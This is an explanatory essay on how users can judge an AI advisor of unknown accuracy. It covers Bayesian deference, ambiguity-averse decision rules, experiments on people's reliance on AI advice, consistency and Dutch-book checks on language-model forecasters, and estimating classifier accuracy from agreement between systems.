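The collector can work out whether to let the AI decide without learning whether any letter is genuine. However, she has to supply a prior, meaning the credences she holds, before seeing any outcomes, about how often each report is right. The whole calculation depends on her figures of 70% and "always", and total trust doesn't specify where she should get them.

Dorst and colleagues do place some limits on what a person who defers can believe. Her credence must be a weighted average of the credences the expert might have. The collector's 85% meets this condition because it lies between 75% and 100%. If she were only 60% confident that a letter was genuine and knew that the AI never reports less than 75%, she could not totally trust it. But these limits only require her attitudes to be consistent, and two people with consistent attitudes can reach opposite verdicts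 on the same AI, as the insurance assessor and her colleague do.

Dorst and colleagues leave open the related question of what makes evidence, objective chances or other experts fit to defer to. Their theory describes what a user must believe about an expert to defer to it. It does not show that she has good grounds for that belief, so the collector would meet its conditions even if her figures were wishful thinking.

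Checked cases can supply such grounds. The collector could test the AI on letters with a documented history and on forgeries made for the purpose. The measured frequencies would then replace her guesses, as they do in Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark. Suppose that at first she considers every possible accuracy rate after a 100% report equally likely. If she checks n letters with that report and all of them are genuine, her credence that the next one is genuine becomes

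(n + 1) / (n + 2)

It starts at 50% and reaches 97%, enough to justify a price of $97, after 32 letters. A friend starts at 70%, but holds that opinion as firmly as if he had already checked ten letters and found seven genuine. After n more letters, all genuine, his credence is (n + 7) / (n + 10), so he needs 90 to reach 97%. With enough checks the two will agree closely, whatever they thought at first. Neither will ever reach 100%, so no record of success, however long, would make them fully trust a system that reports 100%.

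As with the DNA programs, the test cases must resemble the real ones, and a dealer's best forgeries may be harder to detect than any she could commission. She would then have to judge how much less accurate the AI might be on those, and her prior would enter the calculation again.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a user could also learn by trial and error, leaving some of a series of decisions to the AI, making others herself and comparing the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard algorithm for such problems settled on the better policy in a variety of set-ups. They add that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise, since a user may not be able to risk the mistakes she would learn from. She also has to see how the decisions turned out, and the collector may never find out.

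Without checks or visible results, she and her friend would keep the figures they started with. A third person who could not settle on a single prior would be unable to do the calculation.

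## An AI advisor of unknown accuracy: deciding under ambiguity

The letter collector could decide whether to let her AI system buy for her because she had a figure for how often each of its reports was right. Many users have no such figure. Economists call uncertainty "risk" when the probabilities are known and "ambiguity" when they are unknown.

The standard illustration comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 imagined two urns of 100 balls each. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball from either urn and wins $100 if the colours match. Many people prefer the known urn whichever colour they have named. No single set of probabilities can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown one. If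 they also prefer it when betting on black, they must think the same of black, yet the two chances have to add up to 100%. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

### One range, several decisions

An AI system whose accuracy nobody has measured precisely resembles the unknown urn. In an invented example, a museum curator has to sort a large bequest of letters into genuine and forged. She is right 60% of the time, judging by past letters whose origin historians later settled. She can't test the AI on those letters, because its training data may include the published verdicts. In the only independent trial, experts confirmed 40 of the AI's 100 answers, rejected 10 and could not settle the other 50. As with the bail tool, this gives only a range, so she assumes the AI's accuracy on the bequest is between 40% and 90%.

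Before seeing any of the AI's answers, she must fix a policy for the whole bequest. She can judge every letter herself, follow the AI on every letter, or follow it on a share λ of letters chosen at random. If the AI's accuracy is p, the share of letters she can expect to sort correctly is

λp + (1 − λ) × 60%

Under maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, a person ranks each option by its worst expected result over all the probabilities she considers possible. Following the AI could get as few as 40% of the letters right, while the curator's own judgement gets 60% right however accurate the AI is, so she relies on her own judgement.

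If she is willing to treat every accuracy from 40% to 90% as equally likely (a uniform prior), she can average them instead. The AI's expected accuracy is then 65%, so she follows it on every letter.

The statistician Leonard Savage set out a third rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the one that would have been best had the AI's accuracy been known, and the rule is to make the largest possible regret as small as possible. If the curator relies on herself and the AI would have been right 90% of the time, her regret is 30 points. If she follows the AI and it is right only 40% of the time, her regret is 20 points. Forced to choose one or the other, she follows the AI. If she can divide the letters, she does better still by following it on

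(90 − 60) / (90 − 40) = 60%

of them, which limits her regret to 12 points.

| Policy | Correct if the AI is right 40% of the time | Correct if it is right 90% of the time | Average, uniform prior | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on herself | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30 points |
| Follow the AI on 60% of letters | 48% | 78% | 63% | 12 points |
| Always follow the AI | 40% | 90% | 65% | 20 points |

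The smooth model of ambiguity (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) covers the range from the uniform prior to maxmin. A person using it assigns probabilities to the AI's possible accuracies, but before averaging, she passes each expected result u through a function φ that gives bad results more weight. A common choice is φ(u) = −e^(−αu), where a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity. With a uniform prior and α = 2, the curator values following the AI as much as following one known to be 62.9% accurate, so she follows it. With α = 10, the equivalent accuracy is 56.2%, and she relies on herself. She switches at an α of about 5. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) note in *Reacting to ambiguous messages* that the smooth model approaches maxmin as α grows without limit.

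If the curator can divide the letters, the smooth model is less severe. Even with α = 10, she would follow the AI on about a quarter of them, because following it on a small share raises her average and adds very little ambiguity.

### Whether to be pessimistic

The main argument for letting ambiguity aversion guide reliance is that a person who doesn't know where in the range the AI's accuracy falls has no good reason to choose one prior over another, yet the choice can determine whether she relies on the AI. A uniform prior seems neutral only because people usually state accuracy as a percentage. The curator could also describe the AI by the number of wrong answers it gives for each right one, which lies between 1/9 and 3/2. If she treats every ratio in that range as equally likely, the AI's expected accuracy falls to 58.4%, and she should rely on herself. With maxmin she needs neither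 prior, and by relying on herself she can promise the museum 60% accuracy however bad the AI proves to be.

The main argument against maxmin is that it gives the worst case all the weight, however unlikely it is. If the AI's accuracy were somewhere between 59% and 99%, the curator would still rely on herself, giving up a possible gain of 39 percentage points to avoid a possible loss of one. Maxmin would instead favour the AI if her own accuracy were the less certain of the two, for example if she knew only that she was right between 35% and 85% of the time.

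Minimax regret avoids the first problem, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the museum also owns a second AI system, which is right 80% of the time if the first is right 40% of the time, and 30% of the time if the first is right 90% of the time. The curator's largest regret is now 30 points for relying on herself, 40 for following the first AI and 60 for following the second, so she switches from the first AI to her own judgement.

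She can also learn more from her evidence than the range suggests. The AI got 80% of the settled letters right, so its overall accuracy is as low as 40% only if it got all 50 unsettled letters wrong. If it got just 20 of those 50 right, it matched her 60%. The unsettled letters are probably harder, so she can't assume it got 80% of them right too, but she can ask whether 40% of them is plausible. That is a better basis for a decision than either the worst case alone or a prior chosen for its simplicity. Pessimism is easier to defend when she can't answer even that question, or when her mistakes would harm somebody else.

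### When advice widens the range

An AI of unknown accuracy can also leave a user less certain about a particular question than before she asked it. Suppose the curator is exactly 50% confident that a letter is genuine, and the AI is equally accurate on genuine and forged letters. If it reports "genuine", Bayes' rule gives

P(letter is genuine | report of "genuine") = 0.5p / [0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)] = p

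If the AI reports "genuine", her credence that the letter is genuine is p, which could be anything from 40% to 90%. If it reports "forged", her credence is 1 − p, which could be anything from 10% to 60%. Either way, her credence goes from exactly 50% to a range 50 points wide that still includes 50%.

This effect is called dilation. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2019) credits the statistician I. J. Good with first discussing it, in 1974. It occurs here only because the AI might be less accurate than a coin toss. If the curator could rule out accuracies below 55%, a report of "genuine" would leave her between 55% and 90% confident, above where she started.

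Dilation can make free advice seem worth refusing. Suppose a dealer offers her the letter for $45, and it is worth $100 to the museum if genuine and nothing if forged. Without the AI, she expects a gain of $5 and buys it. If she uses maxmin after hearing the AI, she declines whatever it reports. The letter's expected value could be as low as $40 after a report of "genuine" and $10 after a report of "forged". She can foresee this, so she would pay up to $5 not to hear the report.

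With a uniform prior, she would welcome it, because she could expect to gain $10 by buying after "genuine", when the letter is worth $65 on average, and declining after "forged". Good proved in 1967 that people who have a single prior, update it by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence.

The best maxmin plan, judged beforehand, is to buy the letter whatever the AI reports, which gives an expected gain of $5 at every possible accuracy. If the curator could hear the report and still carry out this plan, the advice would do no harm. She has a reason to refuse it only because she expects to abandon the plan. Kellner and colleagues point out that an ambiguity-averse person must, in some situations, violate either dynamic consistency, which requires carrying out the plan that looked best at the start, or consequentialism, which requires deciding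 only by what can still happen. Refusing advice is a sensible precaution for someone who knows she will violate dynamic consistency, but a person who can stick to a plan doesn't need it. The case for refusing is therefore a point against combining maxmin with this way of updating.

Kellner and colleagues describe conflicting experimental evidence on whether people avoid dilating signals. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) measured what people would pay for an even bet with and without such a signal, and found that the signal did not lower the amount. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) found that people preferred a bet that paid slightly less but for which the signal was irrelevant, and that they preferred not to see the signal when they had the choice.

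### Signals of unknown accuracy in the laboratory

Epstein and Halevy tested how people update on a signal when they don't know how accurate it is. Participants bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with nine balls of one colour and one of the other, with red and black equally likely to be the majority. They then learned the colour of a ball from a second urn, which had the same contents plus equal numbers of extra red and black balls. For 68 participants, the second urn had five extra balls of each colour, so a ball drawn from it matched the majority colour 70% of the time. For another 86, it had either no extra balls or 45 of each colour, and they weren't told which, so the ball matched the majority either 90% or 54% of the time.

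Participants valued the bet by naming the winning chance at which an ordinary lottery would be equally attractive. If they updated by Bayes' rule, the average of their figures after each of the two possible colours should equal their figure beforehand. The two were within 2.5 points of each other for 47% of people who knew the signal's accuracy and 31% of those who did not. Among people who made no obvious errors, such as updating in the wrong direction, the shares were 64% and 40%.

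The ambiguous signal moved people in both directions, although under maxmin we would expect it to make them pessimistic. Among the same careful participants, 14% lowered their average figure with the known signal and 27% with the ambiguous one. The share who raised it was 23% with the known signal and 33% with the ambiguous one.

Kellner and colleagues looked for hedging, which means choosing an answer that does tolerably well however the ambiguity resolves. They asked 119 students to guess a number between 0 and 100 and paid them more the closer they came. A computer's message always revealed whether the number was below 50. For higher numbers, the message used one symbol if the number was below a known cut-off, such as 86, and another if it was above. The colour of a ball from a hidden urn determined which symbol meant "below" and which meant "above".

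If students know the urn is half red and half blue, the two symbols carry no information, and the best guess is 75. If they don't know the mix, a guess of 75 has an expected error of 10.4 when the number is below the cut-off of 86 and 18 when it is above. A guess of 80 has an expected error of 13 in both cases, so a maxmin student, who minimizes the worst-case expected error, would choose 80.

Among ambiguity-averse students who had shown they could update correctly, raising the cut-off by 10 raised guesses by about 1.3 when the mix was unknown, after adjustment for people's tendency to drift towards any number they have just seen. Maxmin predicts a rise of 3.5 to 4.2. Kellner and colleagues interpret the observed rise as hedging. When the mix was known, guesses rose by about 1.0. That rise was not statistically significant, but it is so close to 1.3 that the experiment gives only weak evidence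 that ambiguity made a difference.

The set-up also shows why someone who dislikes ambiguity may still want ambiguous advice. With a cut-off of 86, a maxmin student's expected error is 12.75 with the message and 25 without it. Learning whether the number is below 50 halves the error to 12.5, and not knowing what the symbols mean adds only 0.25.

### Hiding and disclosing an AI's accuracy

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 people five transcripts each from a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. Participants picked the real person in each transcript. They then saw an AI's choice for each one and could switch to it, with a possible $3 bonus for a correct final answer. The researchers selected the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of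 the five, and told about half the participants how accurate it was.

The advisor that was 60% accurate improved people's guesses by about as much whether or not they knew its accuracy. The 20% accurate advisor made people less accurate than they had been alone when they didn't know its accuracy, but telling them its accuracy prevented this. The 40% accurate advisor did not improve people's accuracy in either condition.

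People who did not know the AI's accuracy evidently did not prepare for the worst case, since doing so would have meant ignoring all three advisors. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how many of the AI's guesses they thought were right, and attribute the excessive switching to participants expecting the weaker advisors to be more accurate than they were. In the curator's terms, these participants behaved more like people with an optimistic prior than people using maxmin.

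Disclosure may help less outside the laboratory. Participants learned how many of these five answers were right, which was possible only because the experimenters knew the correct answers. A developer can usually report only accuracy on other questions.

### Suspending judgement

The curator has to sort every letter, but people can often leave a question open. Suppose a visitor has no opinion about a letter and only the curator's AI to go on. The visitor scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Under maxmin, the visitor should say "I don't know", because following the AI could score −0.2 on average. Under a uniform prior, the visitor should follow the AI, for an expected score of 0.3. The same is true under minimax regret, because the maximum regret is 0.2 for following the AI and 0.8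 for saying "I don't know".

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people decline to answer less often when they can consult an AI. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the language model they used almost always got these wrong. In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without access to the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it.

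Another experiment, with 812 people, added financial stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

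With money at stake, people consulted the AI slightly less often, 4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4, but they did not decline questions significantly more often. For those playing for money, these percentages imply an average loss of about 1.3 cents a question without the AI and 6.4 cents with it. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the result, because the tool was unreliable. That is true if reliance is judged by its outcome. But the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, and someone who usually got good answers from AI systems could reasonably have expected another. The experiment is better evidence that people expected a lot from the AI than that they reasoned badly from those expectations. It remains untested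 whether people would stop declining to the same degree if the AI were usually right.

People may also be unable to avoid the advice. In a later experiment by the same team, people saw the AI's answer without asking for it. When no money was at stake, the share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

A developer can also build the AI to abstain. If it abstains on questions it is likely to get wrong, the advice it does give becomes more reliable. Suppose an AI would be right 65% of the time if it always answered, but only 35% of the time on the hardest quarter of questions. If it abstained on that quarter, 75% of the answers it gave would be right.

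In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to an AI advisor when they never learn whether its advice was right. They analyzed data from 455 people, who each made eight decisions about personal finance. Participants first chose an option, then saw any advice the AI gave and decided whether to change their choice. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions, and the instructions explained that it made recommendations only when its input was judged to be beneficial. For the others, it always gave advice. The researchers then measured how often participants adopted the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, for which everyone received advice.

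| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial expertise highly (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Self-rated experts and everyone else differed significantly in how they responded to abstention, though the fall among everyone else was not significant by itself. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline among the self-rated experts. On questions they had first answered wrongly, they adopted advice at similar rates before any abstention, 61% in one condition and 57% in the other. Afterwards, the rate was 67% with the abstaining AI and 41% with the one that always advised. People's responses to abstention depended on how expert they believed they were and were not predicted by their actual accuracy.

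Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that self-rated experts tire of comparing advice with their own judgement, and that abstention lets them rest. These participants reported less mental effort with the abstaining AI. But by the study's estimate, this reduction in effort accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

None of these changes reflected a difference in accuracy. The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain, and all of its recommendations were sound. A user who saw "No advice available" could not distinguish this system from one that abstains only where it would probably be wrong. To tell them apart, someone would have to make both systems answer the questions they had skipped and check those answers against the truth.

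## Checking a system's answers against each other

A user who cannot check an AI system's answers against the truth can still check whether they are consistent with each other. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a system that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least 1 percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. A candidate who wins by at least 5 points also wins by at least 1, so the second chance cannot be larger than the first. The user can therefore tell before the election that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

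Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this reasoning into a general method. They assume that every question has a true answer, even if nobody knows it. A consistency check starts from a relation P between questions that people can verify, and derives a relation Q that must hold between the true answers:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the questions, and y₁, y₂ and so on are their true answers. In the election example, P is the fact that winning by 5 points implies winning by 1, and Q is the rule that winning by 1 must be at least as probable as winning by 5. If the system's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong.

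The check does not show which answer is wrong, just as the conflicting averages did not show which investment forecaster was miscalibrated.

### Chess, forecasts and legal judgements

Fluri and colleagues tried the method on three subjects where people have trouble judging whether an answer is correct. The first was chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, plays better than any human, so people are poor judges of its evaluations. Leela rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Some pairs of positions must have the same rating, such as those before and after a player's only legal move, because a forced move cannot change who should win. The table shows how often Leela's ratings of such a pair differed by more than a given amount.

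| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

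Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move allowed checkmate.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But an algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random testing did, so a low failure rate may only mean that the testing was not thorough.

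Fluri and colleagues regard such flaws as a major barrier to trusting current models with critical decisions. The chess results don't support this very well, because an amateur who followed all of Leela's recommendations would still play far better than she could alone. Contradictions prove that a system makes mistakes, but a user deciding whether to rely on it also needs to know whether she would make fewer on her own.

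The second subject was forecasting. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models current in 2023, about future events. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2. For the first two checks in the table, that means a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

| Check | What must hold | Strong failures, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong failures, GPT-4 |
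|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts move in the only possible direction over time, so a world record never gets worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

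Language models can give different answers to the same question when it is repeated, but this variation explained less than 20% of the strong paraphrase failures. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the simpler checks but only slightly better on the Bayes' rule check.

For the legal tests, Fluri and colleagues first used a model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They reworded the fact that the model weighted most heavily, without changing its meaning. This reversed the prediction in 50% of the cases where the model had predicted no violation.

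They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects, and about altered versions of them with better or worse criminal records. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail but would have granted it if the record had been worse. A court could run this test on defendants it detained, whose outcomes it will never observe. However, the test assumes that a worse record should never help a defendant, which is less certain than the rules of chess. Some of the altered records replaced a misdemeanour with a felony, and whether people arrested for felonies are more likely to be rearrested is an empirical question. If bail depends on that risk, both of the model's answers could be right.

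### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) designed ten checks for probability forecasts and measured each failure by the risk-free profit someone could make from it.

Suppose a system gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. A trader sells it two tickets. One costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the event happens, and the other costs $0.50 and pays $1 if it does not. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not the event happens, so the system loses 10 cents. Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can make a Dutch book against a set of forecasts if and only if no single probability distribution fits them all.

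If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this forever, so the profit would have no limit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves a forecast from f to p gains log(p/f) if the event happens and log[(1 − p)/(1 − f)] if it doesn't, where a negative gain is a loss. The arbitrage measure V is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee. For an event with forecast f and its negation with forecast g,

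V = −2 log[√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)]

With f = 0.6 and g = 0.5, V is about 0.010. The trader earns this by moving the forecasts to about 55% and 45%, which add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is 0.01 or more, so this example only just fails. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. The sum of forecasts of 89% and 1% is also 10 points away from 100%, but their V is 0.057.

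Another check concerns conditional probability:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

In an invented example, a system gives a city a 50% chance of bidding for the Olympics, a 60% chance of winning if it bids, and a 40% chance of both bidding and winning. The first two forecasts imply that the third should be 30% (50% × 60%). For these forecasts, V is 0.011, and the trader would move them to about 53%, 65% and 35%.

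This check is harder to pass by accident than the negation check. A system that answered 50% to every question would pass the negation check every time, but it would fail this one because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

### How well consistency tracked accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 they generated from news articles, all with known outcomes. They compared fewer than 15 forecasters, built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured accuracy with the Brier score. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency and inaccuracy rose together in a straight line.

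| Check, scored by the arbitrage measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional-probability check was the best indicator of accuracy on the website questions and the second best on the news questions. The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 20, all based on very few forecasters, so it probably overstates the relationship. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check even tended to be less accurate.

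Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may just be better at both tasks. They also compared forecasting accuracy with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge and found weaker correlations, of 0.55 and 0.38. This suggests that the checks measure something more specific than general ability, though the evidence again comes from few forecasters.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including newer ones like Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model for the probability that a stock's return on the next trading day would fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee for each dollar staked at fixed prices. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

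The models' ranking by consistency was close to their ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But while consistency varied a hundredfold, Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A user could have picked one of the more accurate models by its consistency, but would have gained little accuracy. Some models may also have learned the actual returns in training. A model that had memorised them would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly consistent, which could account for part of the correlation.

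Andrews and Sarkar found that even the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, contradicted itself more when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. Its contradictions almost disappeared when it received all 14 questions about a stock together. A user who asks related questions in one conversation may therefore get answers that the system has made to fit each other, so asking the questions separately is a stricter test.

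### Correcting inconsistent forecasts

Since inconsistent forecasts must contain an error, making them consistent might be expected to improve them. In a limited sense it always does. If the forecasts of 60% and 50% become 55% and 45%, the two Brier penalties change as follows:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts, total penalty | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| Corrected forecasts, total penalty | 0.405 | 0.605 |
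| Original forecast of the event only | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| Corrected forecast of the event only | 0.203 | 0.303 |

The correction lowers the total whatever happens, but a user usually wants the answer to one question. If the event happens, the original 60% forecast was better than the corrected one.

Paleka and colleagues tested corrections of this kind on GPT-4o-mini. Their program took a question, generated related ones, and replaced the model's forecast with the value a trader would have moved it to. Applying the negation correction four times cut failures on the negation check from 43% to 9%, but failures on the conditional-probability check rose from 88% to 96%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Applying the paraphrase correction four times cut paraphrase failures from 27% to 3% and improved the Brier score to 0.175. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the corrections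 did not reliably improve either accuracy or consistency on other checks.

Yuan and colleagues argue that such corrections ignore the reasons behind each forecast. One forecast may rest on recent polls and another on the state of the economy, and a good correction would combine both kinds of evidence. They trained a small language model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with web search, so contradictions persisted in newer models.

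| Method | Reduction in inconsistency | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | 82–90% | −9.3% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | 100% | −2.8% |
| Language model without this training | 100% | +4.0% |

The last two methods both produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but one made the original forecasts more accurate and the other made them less accurate. No consistency check could have shown which was which. The trained model was the most accurate, but it was trained partly on questions whose outcomes were known, so its success does not show that consistency alone would have improved the forecasts.

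### Questions that resolve in 2028

Consistency checks are most useful for forecasts that nobody can score yet. Paleka and colleagues published 900 questions whose answers will be known by the end of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. From these they built 3,000 groups of related questions, 300 for each check. A version of GPT-4o failed 66% of the conditional-probability checks and 49% of the negation checks, but only 7% of the checks like the election example.

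*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast reduced its average arbitrage score on the set by 15%. The score improved by 75% on the check for the chance that two events both happen, but worsened on the negation check. Nobody can tell whether the model also became more accurate on these questions until they resolve.

The checks also work on longer-range forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of single-day stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar.

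The answers to the 2028 questions do not exist yet, so they cannot leak into a model's training data. A developer could still train a model to answer the questions consistently, and Paleka and colleagues suggest that future sets keep some questions secret. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes small models that lost their inconsistency after training that penalised forecasts a trader could exploit. Their accuracy on factual questions also improved, so training for consistency can do more than help a model pass consistency checks. But improvement on one check may not carry over to others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while strong paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

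### The weight of a passed check

A system can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Its forecasts are consistent with each other, so no trader could make a Dutch book against it (a set of bets that guarantees a profit whatever happens). But a trader who bet against it that the stock market would have an ordinary day would win.

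Real systems also make mistakes consistently. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave financial questions with known answers to models from two leading families and scored the consistency of the responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the wrong answers, 60% scored 0.8 or more.

As with the audit of diagnostic tools, the weight of a pass depends on how often a wrong answer would pass too. Let π be the user's credence that an answer is right before the check, r the chance that a right answer passes, and w the chance that a wrong one does. Then

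P(right | passed) = πr / [πr + (1 − π)w]

In a hypothetical example, an analyst is 70% confident in an AI system's answer about a company's debts. She asks a related question and checks whether the two answers are consistent. A right answer passes this check 90% of the time, but it can fail if the answer to the related question is wrong.

| Chance that a wrong answer passes | Her credence after a pass | Her credence after a failure |
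|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 21% |
| 60% | 78% | 37% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, a failed check still proves that one of the two answers is wrong, but it gives her no reason to suspect the one she cares about.

More checks help only if they can catch different mistakes. If wrong answers pass each check 60% of the time, and the results are independent given whether the answer is right, passing ten checks raises her credence above 99%. But the system may have confused two companies with similar names, in which case all its answers may fit the wrong one. If every answer that passes the first check would also pass the other nine, her credence stays at 78%.

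Like the regulator who tested the audit, she needs questions with known answers to learn how often wrong answers pass her check. Zhang and colleagues found 60%, but for one subject and one way of scoring consistency, so she cannot assume that figure applies to her check. She would also have to measure her own rate again if the developer later trained the system on her kind of check.

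## Estimating accuracy from agreement between systems

An AI system that has confused two companies may answer every question about them consistently. A system from another developer might not have made the same mistake, so a user can ask both and see whether they disagree. If at least three systems answer the same questions and their errors are independent, a user can also estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any of the right answers.

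### Three systems and no answer key

Suppose two systems answer the same yes-or-no questions, one with accuracy p and the other with accuracy q. Their errors are independent if a mistake by one system makes a mistake by the other on the same question neither more nor less likely. The systems agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

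2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is a system's advantage over guessing. It is 1 for a system that is always right, 0 for a coin toss and −1 for a system that is always wrong.

Two systems are not enough to estimate accuracy from agreement, because their one agreement rate depends on two unknown accuracies. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%. A third system adds one unknown accuracy and two more agreement rates, which gives three equations for three unknowns.

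In an invented example, an archivist asks three AI systems whether each of 1,000 undated photographs was taken before 1950. A and B agree on 74% of the photographs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If x, y and z are the three systems' advantages over guessing, then

xy = 0.48, xz = 0.32, yz = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives x² = 0.64, so x is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. It follows that y is 0.6 and z is 0.4. But x could also be −0.8, which has the same square, and this leads to a second solution:

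| System | Accuracy | Accuracy in the mirror solution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 30% |

Three systems that were mostly wrong in this way would agree exactly as often as three that were mostly right. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) rules out this mirror solution by assuming that more than half of the systems do better than guessing. The archivist's three products are all positive, so the advantages all have the same sign, and she only needs to assume that one system beats a coin toss. That is usually a safe assumption, but it can fail on questions where a popular misconception leads most systems to the wrong answer.

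The accuracies also tell her how much to believe about a single photograph. Suppose she starts with no opinion about its date and all three systems say "before 1950". The chance that they are right is

(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 98.8%

If A's answer is "before 1950" and the other two systems' answer is "later", A has a 49% chance of being right, even though it is the most accurate of the three.

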